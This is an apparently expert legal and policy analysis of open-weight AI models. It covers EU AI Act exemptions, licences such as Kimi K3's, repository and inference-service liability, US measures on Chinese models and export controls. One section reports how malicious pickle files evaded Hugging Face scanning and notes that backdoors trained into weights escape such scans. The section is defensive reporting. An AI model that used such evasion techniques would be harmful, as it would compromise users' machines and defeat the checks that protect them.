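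The licence published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* has a clause for companies that, directly or through an affiliate, let customers run or fine-tune language models with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. The clause does not cover internal use, products that only embed the model in specific features, or services that only relay requests to other hosts. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

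Willison (2026) compares these terms with those of Kimi K2, which added to the MIT licence only a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. That requirement is a form of attribution, so K2 had a reasonable case for the exemption. K3 has no such case, because its licence requires some businesses to negotiate for rights that others receive automatically.

### What counts as monetisation

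Kimi K3 would probably fail the third condition too. The Commission considers a model monetised if its provider charges for commercial use or for use above a certain scale, even if other uses are free. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which cites Reuters. The talks were at an early stage and had not produced an agreement.

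A provider also monetises a model if users must buy support or training to get access, or if the model is available only on the provider's own site and users there must pay or see paid advertisements. Requiring personal data also counts, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it.

Optional paid services and premium versions do not count as monetisation, as long as the free model remains freely usable. The Warsaw company can therefore publish its weights and charge for a hosted version of the same model. Under Recital 103, uploading a model to an open repository is not monetisation in itself. Transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, do not count either.

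The Commission arguably reads "monetisation" too broadly. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not mention it, and a recital cannot add a condition to a binding article. The Commission is also stricter than its own source, recital 103, which allows a provider to use personal data to improve compatibility and interoperability as well as security. The results can be odd. A small laboratory loses the exemption if it pays for bandwidth with advertisements on the only page where it offers its model, yet a large company can keep it while earning millions from hosting its openly published model.

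The reply is that lawmakers meant the exemption to encourage sharing. If commercial suppliers could use it while controlling access, they would avoid documentation that their closed competitors have to write, and their paying customers would not receive it. This argument is convincing for compulsory support contracts and for licences like Kimi K3's. It is weaker for advertisements and personal data, at least where anyone can download the model once and repost it freely. A court could still treat recital 103 as explaining what "free and open-source" means, so providers would be unwise to ignore the recital.

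### When the base model's licence fails

If the Warsaw company started from Kimi K3, it would probably not qualify for the exemption, even if it added no terms of its own. Moonshot's condition on large hosting businesses also covers "derivative works", so the company could not release the new weights without that condition. Llama's licence creates the same difficulty, because anyone who redistributes a derivative must pass on Meta's agreement with it.

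The company could publish only an adapter under Apache 2.0 and claim the exemption, but its case would be weak. It could argue that only the modification needs an open licence, because the adapter contains none of the original weights and recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. But the exemption applies to a general-purpose model, and an adapter isn't one until someone loads it with the base model. Users would still have to accept Moonshot's terms to run the combination. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor its FAQ addresses this argument.

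An open base licence does not guarantee the exemption. Apache 2.0, for example, lets a company that modifies the model release its version under closed terms, but the company would then need to meet the full duties for its modification. Fine-tuners who expect to become providers should read the original developer's licence before training, since the licence label on an intermediate copy may be wrong.

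### The duties that remain

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the exemption lifts three duties and leaves two. Models with systemic risk get no relief.

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Lifted | Applies |
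| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security | Does not apply | Applies |

Without the exemption, the technical documentation would cover the model's architecture, training process, data, computing and energy use. Companies that build on the model would also receive instructions for integrating it and details of where its data came from and how the provider selected the data. With an exempt model, these companies must rely on the public information on its use and the training summary.

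The Commission keeps the copyright duties because published weights reveal little about the training data. In its copyright policy, the provider must explain how it identifies and respects rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining.

A modifier's policy and summary cover only the data used for the modification, so a fine-tuner can write both without having seen the base model's training data. In its summary, the Warsaw company describes its own Central European text and any other data it used, such as answers generated by another model. It also names the base model and links to the original developer's summary, but it does not have to confirm that the developer's summary is accurate.

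An older model may not have a training-data summary to link to yet, because providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Even then, the Commission accepts gaps in the summary if information about the data is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided the provider discloses and justifies them. A fine-tuner who builds on an older model should record which version they used and what its provider had disclosed at the time.

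The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models because it is based on transparency, and an open licence does not show that a model is safe. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers examine the model, which is valuable, but it also prevents the provider from withdrawing the model if those researchers find something dangerous.

A provider who misjudges a licence is unlikely to face a fine straight away. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails.

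### Open-source AI systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems, such as chatbots built on a model, from the Act if they are released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover prohibited systems, high-risk systems or systems with transparency duties under Article 50.

The last exception covers most generative AI. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. If the Warsaw company publishes a free desktop assistant under Apache 2.0, it still has these duties. Article 2(12) therefore removes very little, since systems outside all three exceptions had few duties to begin with. The main one is to support staff's understanding of AI, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus,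 has already softened it.

The omnibus also defines when a provider breaches its bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content. A system intended for either purpose is illegal, whatever its licence. A general image generator is also illegal if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without "significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Recital 12 mentions precautions such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

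When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but authorities should consider how the provider distributed the system, including through open-source release. This helps a publisher who can't update copies on other people's computers, but it does not excuse releasing an image generator with no safeguards. It is unclear whether loading a ready-made adapter would count as a "significant" modification. Loading one takes little skill, so a publisher can't safely assume that it would. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

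### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

High-risk systems include those that companies use to screen job applicants or price life insurance. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. Under Article 25, someone else becomes the provider of an existing system if they do any of the following:

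- **Put their name on it.** A reseller markets another company's high-risk recruitment tool as its own. The two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- **Substantially modify it.** A customer retrains the model inside the recruitment tool in a way the original assessment did not foresee, and this affects the tool's compliance or changes its purpose.
- **Give it a high-risk purpose.** An insurer prices life insurance with a letter-drafting assistant.

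The one-third threshold doesn't determine whether a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification. A small adapter that changes how the recruitment tool ranks applicants could be one, although the person who trained it would not be a model provider. Someone who builds a new high-risk system from downloaded weights is its provider regardless of Article 25, because they developed it themselves.

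After any of these changes, the previous provider is no longer responsible for that system but must help the new provider. The European Union's amendments specify this help as technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that others must not turn the system into a high-risk one, so a company that publishes a general assistant should include that statement in its documentation.

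Article 25(4) may cause more trouble for people who publish models. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with whoever supplies its components, covering the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. The omnibus added AI models to the list of components. Suppliers of openly licensed components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

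Read literally, Article 25(4) would require an insurer that builds a high-risk system on the Lisbon developer's weights to have an agreement with the developer, even if the two have never had any contact. A court might sensibly decide that making a file available for anyone to download is not "supplying" it to the insurer. The omnibus also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for "providers and operators" who breach these rules, but an individual who gives a model away may be neither. The insurer's obligations are clearer. If it can't get an agreement, it should choose another model or test this one enough to support its conformity assessment, though testing alone may not satisfy Article 25(4).

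The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, but left most of the other dates alone:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026; for marking generated content, 2 December 2026 if the system was already on the market |
| New bans on sexual content | 2 December 2026 |
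| High-risk uses such as recruitment and life insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when their rules start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. Under recital 39 of the omnibus, further copies of an unchanged system are also exempt. A company that sells a recruitment tool before December 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, but fine-tuning the model inside it after that date might bring the whole tool under the high-risk rules.

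## What repositories and inference services owe

The Lisbon developer's model reaches most of its users through a repository and an inference service. The repository's operator rarely knows what people do with a file after downloading it, whereas the inference service's operator receives every request and can refuse to answer. The two services have different legal duties, even when one company runs both. Hugging Face, for example, stores models for free, but also rents out machines that run them and lets users build small web applications, called Spaces, around a model.

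### Repositories under EU product and AI law

Under recital 20 of the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting a product on an open repository does not by itself make the product available on the market. A repository becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially itself. Distributors must check that products carry the CE marking and stop supplying any they have reason to believe break the rules, which would be impossible for a site hosting three million models.

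The recital does not make clear how a repository may earn money. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes Algorithmia, an early site that took a fee whenever a customer queried a model that someone else had uploaded. Charging such a fee looks like commercial supply. Hugging Face sells premium deployment features but lets anyone download the public files, so the recital should protect its ordinary hosting. A repository is also unlikely to be the steward of everything it stores, because it does little for most uploads beyond hosting them.

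The AI Act has no category for repositories. Gorwa and Veale thought repositories might count as distributors of AI systems, which would conflict with the EU rules that protect hosts from liability for what users upload. Article 2(5) of the adopted Act leaves those rules unchanged, and a set of weights alone is a model, not a system. In serious cases, authorities can still use EU market surveillance law to order online intermediaries to take down a particular file.

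### The Digital Services Act

Most of a repository's EU duties come from the Digital Services Act, the law on online intermediaries. The Act applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request, and adds duties for online platforms, which also make that information public. The Commission applies it to Apple's and Google's app stores, so it almost certainly covers a public repository of model files too, although it does not mention AI models.

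The Act protects a host from liability for illegal content that users upload, as long as the host does not know about the content or removes it promptly after learning of it. A host can lose this protection by taking an active role, for instance by promoting particular uploads. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

Every host must give people a way to report illegal content, decide on the reports carefully, and give uploaders reasons when it removes or restricts their content. It must also apply its own terms proportionately. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from most of the additional duties of online platforms, such as running an internal complaints system.

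The strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller. They consider user numbers a poor measure for model sites, because a few developers download a model and then affect many people who never visit the site. They are right, because an image generator with 200 downloads could end up in an app with a million users.

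It is also unclear when a model counts as illegal content. The Act's definition covers information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A photograph can be illegal in itself, but most models are merely capable of producing something illegal.

Gorwa and Veale separate two cases. A model may have memorised part of its training data, as the language model GPT-J did with at least 1% of its own. If users can easily extract an illegal text or image, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that text or image. But a model may also combine things it learned separately, such as a real person's face and a naked body, into an image that was never in the training data. Whether the model is illegal in that case depends on the country and the kind of content. UK law on child abuse images, for example, extends to data that someone can convert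 into such an image, which could include some models.

### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects sites that remove material in good faith. A repository would argue that weights are information that the uploader provided. This is plausible, since a federal appeals court applied Section 230 in 2024 to claims against Apple over a fraudulent app in its store. But a claimant could describe the model as a defective product and the repository as part of its supply chain, an argument that has helped some claimants avoid Section 230 in cases about app design.

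Section 230 does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property. For copyright, hosts rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects them if they remove material after a proper notice. Uploaders must reveal their identity to contest a removal, which may deter people who publish models anonymously.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms have had to offer a removal process since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The Act applies to services that mainly provide a forum for user content, such as messages, images, games and audio files. This description fits an image-model site with a public gallery, such as Civitai, more clearly than a repository that mostly stores weights. The duty applies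 to a "visual depiction", so it covers the sample pictures on a model's page but probably not the model file, even though that file can generate more such pictures.

### A takedown, step by step

Suppose a teacher in Porto finds that a repository hosts an adapter that makes an image generator produce naked pictures of her. The adapter's page is named after her and shows four sample images.

Under the Digital Services Act, her notice should contain:

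- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact web address
- her name and email address
- a statement that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete

A notice gives the repository knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. The four samples probably meet this test in any country that bans such images. The adapter is harder to judge because it contains no picture, so she should explain what it does and how the page advertises it.

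The repository can read the adapter's name, description and tags, but it normally can't see the photographs the uploader used for training. It could load the adapter and generate pictures, but this takes staff time and produces more of the images that the teacher wants to stop. Generating them could itself be a crime if the subject were a child.

Gorwa and Veale suggest three standards a moderator might use: what the uploader intended, what people have actually done with the model, and what it could do. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to judge, and here the page makes it obvious. Actual use is hard to investigate because it happens elsewhere. A rule based on capability would remove far too many models, since almost any general image generator can produce a naked body.

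The repository can also remove the adapter for breaking the repository's terms, without deciding whether the adapter is illegal. Either way, it must tell the teacher what it decided. It must also tell the uploader which facts and which law or term it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. Unless the repository is a small company, the uploader then has at least six months to complain to the repository for free.

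The removal affects one page on one site, so people who have already downloaded the adapter keep it and may upload it again under another name. A repository can block exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, but quantising the adapter or merging it into a full model changes the hash. The Take It Down Act's requirement to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies" has the same limit. European courts can also order a host to remove equivalent content, provided the host does not have to independently assess each item. That is workable for a photograph with a new caption, but somebody would have to test a merged model to see whether it could still produce the teacher's likeness.

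### Scans for malicious files

Repositories screen for malicious code much more systematically than for harmful uses, partly because code is easier to check automatically. Pickle files can run code when loaded, so a scanner checks each one for dangerous commands.

JFrog, a software security company, scanned new uploads to Hugging Face and reported about 100 malicious models in February 2024. One opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's computer. Protect AI, another security company, then worked with Hugging Face on a much larger scan. By April 2025 it had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, equal to nearly 4% of the repositories. These issues are warnings, not confirmed attacks, and unusual but harmless code can also trigger them.

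Scanners also miss malicious models. In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two that had escaped detection on Hugging Face because their pickle files were deliberately broken. The harmful instructions came first in the files, so they ran before the loading program reached the error. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing about them.

Repositories' scanning tools check for code that attacks the user's computer. They cannot detect a backdoor trained into the weights, and even a file in the safer safetensors format can contain one. The Digital Services Act does not require repositories to scan, but a host doesn't lose its protection from liability by scanning carefully and in good faith. A repository therefore has good reason to scan and to show users the warnings.

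### What model sites have removed, and why

Gorwa and Veale examined the policies, terms and public discussions of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai up to late 2023. Their study shows how much the sites improvised, but it cannot show how often sites make mistakes, because Gorwa and Veale chose cases that illustrate the difficulties.

In 2022 a YouTuber fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and used it to post there over 30,000 times. The YouTuber also uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. The site had no content policy for such a model. Its chief executive first offered to keep it online if the uploader added warnings and disabled the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. Staff later blocked access completely. Some users objected that a model is only a tool, and researchers who study toxic speech might have had a use for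 it. In 2023 Hugging Face adopted a broader policy, under which it considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

In August 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited political activity. Hugging Face at first redacted the removal request, then said after press reports that the rightsholder had made it. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure led to the request. GitHub had received similar requests from Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide. A repository that enforces every licence on its site lets any component's developer decide what people may say with that component. This is a risk for fine-tuners, who inherit terms from several earlier developers and may not have read them all.

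GitHub has had the same problem with security tools. After it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software, researchers complained that defenders needed such code too. GitHub had drafted a ban on tools that support ongoing attacks, but it adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware. Model sites will need a similar rule now that some open-weight models can find and exploit software flaws by themselves.

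Written policies achieve little without enforcement. In 2019 GitHub banned copies of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs, but several were still on the site in autumn 2023. Civitai began with almost no moderation, but by 2023 it prohibited sexual images of real people. Its staff also reviewed pictures made with models "marked as representing" a real person or a minor, but they relied on uploaders to mark the models. When the site began to remove models, one user described spending an hour downloading the celebrity ones before they disappeared.

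In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched model descriptions on Civitai and Hugging Face and found almost 35,000 models, most of them on Civitai, that reproduced identifiable people. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Some depicted people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes of training. Because the search relied on names and descriptions, it will have missed models whose uploaders hid the subject.

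Payment companies had more effect on Civitai than its critics did. In May 2025 the site lost its card processor over AI-generated explicit content. Days later it banned all models of real people, citing new laws and the demands of new payment partners. Users had saved many of the models, and in July 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, often under neutral names. Payment firms can force a change in days, but they don't owe anyone a statement of reasons, and uploaders cannot appeal to them. They also have little influence over a volunteer repository that takes no payments.

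### Inference services

An inference service can refuse a prompt, check an answer before sending it, slow down or close an account, and replace a faulty model for all its customers overnight. Its logs may be the only evidence of who used a model to write fraudulent letters. A customer who dislikes these controls can download the weights and run them privately, but many customers need the service's hardware, particularly for the largest models.

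An inference service's duties under the AI Act depend on what it sells. A service that offers IBM's Granite, unchanged and under IBM's name, through an application programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to the model, is not Granite's provider because it did not develop it. The Act's duties for distributors concern AI systems. If Granite offered in this way is only a model, the service has no duties under the Act, even though it has the most control over how people use Granite.

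A regulator could dispute this. The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate output. An inference service combines the weights with software that receives requests, adds instructions and filters answers, and the result is arguably an AI system. Each feature the service adds strengthens that argument.

If the service offers Granite through a chat page under its own brand, it is clearly the provider of an AI system, so the transparency duties in Article 50 and the new bans on sexual content apply to it. If an inference service can filter every picture but filters none, it will find it harder than a publisher of weights to argue that it took reasonable precautions.

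An insurer that builds a claims tool on an inference service is normally the provider of that tool. If the tool is high-risk, the insurer will need a written agreement with its component suppliers once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The volunteer who quantised the model may never have heard of the insurer, but the inference service has a contract with it. The service should therefore expect the insurer to ask for test results, known limitations and advance notice of changes to the model.

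The protections for hosts fit inference services poorly. The Digital Services Act protects a company that stores information a user provided, but an inference service generates the output on its own machines. Section 230 does not protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection for this reason. A service could reply that the user wrote the prompt and another company trained the model, but it would be unwise to rely on that defence.

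The Cyber Resilience Act usually does not cover software that customers use only online, but the EU's NIS 2 Directive may apply to the companies that provide it. The directive requires medium-sized and large cloud computing providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Many inference services probably meet its definition of cloud computing, which covers remote access to a shared pool of computing resources that expands with demand.

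### American measures on Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models have made hosting a national security issue in Washington. Most of the measures under discussion are not law.

| Measure | Status | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending act for 2026, provisions on DeepSeek | Law | The Defense Department and its contractors |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek, October 2026 | Binding order | Federal civilian agencies |
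| Executive order on liability for hosts | Considered in 2025 and dropped | Nobody; it would have covered US companies hosting Chinese models |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 | Nobody yet |
| House chairs' recommendations, 20 November 2026 | Proposals | Nobody |

**Purchasing bans.** The defence act bars AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it. The civilian order bans DeepSeek technology from all federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Several states, including Texas and New York, had already banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. These rules don't stop an inference service from offering DeepSeek's models to private customers, but a service that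 sells to the government must exclude them from those sales.

Companies that use Chinese models say it matters where a model runs. DeepSeek's own app sends what users type to the company's servers, but running the weights on an American machine sends nothing to the developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the House committees agree that running models this way substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. It does not remove the risk of a hidden flaw in the weights, which is the better argument for banning the models themselves from sensitive systems.

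In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, says officials who feared stifling innovation stopped the order and several other restrictions, including a plan to put Chinese laboratories on an export blacklist. By July 2026 the idea of a ban was gaining support again, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and some of the ban's opponents left.

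There is a reasonable case for making hosts liable, since an inference service chooses the model, earns money from it and can isolate it from other systems. Its position is much like that of the router company that is responsible for the library in its product, but the Cyber Resilience Act requires only due diligence from that company. A guarantee is a far stricter standard, and nobody can honestly give one for a large neural network, because no test rules out a hidden backdoor. If guarantees were required, small services would probably drop Chinese models, as would any service whose insurer refused to cover them. The reports leave unclear whether "host" would include a repository that only stores the files.

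David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, makes the main objection on behalf of industry, arguing that the leading closed laboratories want the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The objection has some merit, since OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers, but it does not address the security concern.

The administration has so far left released models alone. Its framework for reviewing advanced models before release is voluntary and unpublished, and it expressly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, calls Chinese models a separate fight over "access and procurement".

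The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November carried by the Jerusalem Post, says the aim is to discourage use of these models without imposing new restrictions. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb said its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a limited number of Chinese models only through approved American service providers.

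A disclosure rule would need to define a Chinese model. A company could use a descendant of Qwen without knowing it, because so many derivatives have no documented parent. An inference service knows which file it runs, so a workable rule would probably start by requiring services to tell customers the model's name, version and any documented parent. Customers could then publish that information. People who read the notice on a customer's website would still not know whether the model answers trivial questions or handles payment details.

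On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the foreword, the chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They argue that a model is harder to remove because other companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't mention its origin.

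Airbnb reports that Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one model summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash reports that it has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies told investigators that they had paid nothing to a Chinese developer, so spending data would show little of this use.

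The evidence for dependence is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model could take six months, but that model was embedded in a larger system, and the estimate did not apply to the rest. Six months is also short compared with the years it took to remove Huawei's equipment. The chairs have a better argument about derivatives, which are hard to trace for the same reasons that make any disclosure rule difficult.

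The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, setting a standard for documenting where models come from, and creating an AI bill of materials, which would list a product's components, including the models inside it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, supports such lists but believes they need foundational work before wide use, CyberScoop reports. A list that copied the optional parent field on Hugging Face would have all the gaps that field has.

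None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. The chairs accept part of industry's case. In their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledge that companies may choose these models for their capabilities, lower cost and greater customisation. They therefore also want the government to use the products of American open-weight developers and give those developers access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

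The proposed ban on contract work would affect inference services more than its wording suggests. A government contractor would want its inference service to confirm that no Chinese model, or model derived from one, had handled the work. A service that runs a few well-documented models could confirm this fairly easily, but one that offers hundreds of community fine-tunes would have to trace the origin of each or limit government contractors to a separate list of models.

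## Export controls and the exclusion for published material

Export controls cover what leaves the United States, unlike the American measures on Chinese models, which cover what businesses bring in. The export rules for a model differ greatly depending on whether the public can download it.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover commercial goods, software and technology, including many with military uses. Under section 734.3, they apply to everything in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere in the world. Emailing a file to someone abroad can be an export, and so can showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States.

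An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Anything not on the Commerce Control List is classed as EAR99, and companies can send it to most countries without a licence. They still need one for embargoed countries, for blacklisted recipients and for certain uses, such as nuclear or chemical weapons.

### What counts as published

Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes published information and software from the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website, putting it in an open library, or handing it out at a conference that anyone interested can attend is enough.

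The test is whether people can get the model and pass it on, even if they have to pay for it. A subscription counts as publication if any individual who wants it can buy it, so a paid model can be published for export purposes while its seller is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. A licence that forbids redistribution would fail the test, and Apache 2.0 clearly passes.

A model under Meta's Llama licence, whose terms every redistributor has to pass on, is a less obvious case, but it probably counts as published too. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, encryption source code can be publicly available even if its owner charges royalties on commercial products made with it. That provision covers only encryption, but it suggests that BIS gives more weight to access than to commercial terms. Gated downloads carry more risk. A model is arguably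 still public if everyone who enters an email address gets the file, but it probably isn't published if the publisher picks who may have it.

Whether weights are software is as unsettled in American law as in EU law, but a publisher can largely ignore the question under the EAR, because the regulations exclude both published software and published technology. Information that doesn't meet the EAR's definition of technology isn't covered either.

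Section 734.7 has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver. Commerce added the firearm exception in January 2020, when it took over responsibility for these files from the State Department. The files remain controlled even if anyone can download them. BIS has therefore shown that it can write an exception for a type of file it considers dangerous, but it has not written one for weights.

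The State Department's rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter about publication. *Publicly Available Information*, a Stony Brook University guide for researchers, warns that the ways information can become public depend on which regulations apply. Under ITAR, releasing technical data to the general public, for instance on a website, puts it in the public domain only if the responsible government agency has approved the release. If an engineer at a defence contractor fine-tunes Granite on missile-guidance documents and uploads the result, the upload itself may be an illegal export if users can extract the documents' contents from the weights. Most fine-tuners will never handle such data.

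### The encryption precedent

The US government once tried to control software that people wanted to publish freely, and eventually gave up most of that control. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence to export any of the three. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that the paper was unrestricted.

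In December 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department's regulations already excluded published software, but the exclusion did not cover encryption software. Posting encryption code online counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it, although anyone could print the same code in a book and ship it abroad. Commerce told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export an electronic version that contained controlled code (*Junger v. Daley*, 6th Cir. 2000).

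A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one. According to the majority in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts almost never allow. The majority had three main objections to the licensing system:

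- Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy.
- There was no deadline once they had referred an application to the President.
- Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The government had argued that it was regulating the code's function rather than its expression. The majority replied that a text keeps its constitutional protection even if a machine can also use it. But it expressly left open whether the same reasoning protected object code, the compiled form that a processor runs.

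In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). In January 2000 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a licence exception for open-source encryption code. Publishers no longer had to apply for permission, but they had to email the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time of export, according to archived BIS instructions.

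A few months later, the Sixth Circuit ruled on Junger's appeal. It held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules, without deciding whether national security could justify the old rules. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that a government lawyer had by then told the court that the authorities would not enforce several parts of the remaining regulations.

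BIS dropped most of the email notices in 2021. Publishers of encryption source code now have to send one only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. The law firm Wiley says in *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* that this generally involves proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. BIS expected its changes that year to cut the number of notices by 80%, according to JD Supra. Public encryption source code is now outside the EAR, as long as the publisher sends any notice still required.

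The regulator made the change that freed open-source code, under pressure from the courts. People often describe this as a court victory, but the most famous opinion was withdrawn. Publishers of encryption code rely mainly on a regulation that Commerce could amend, backed by one binding ruling that covers source code in four states.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first American export control on model weights in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the entry covers the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires a licence for every country. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most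 destinations.

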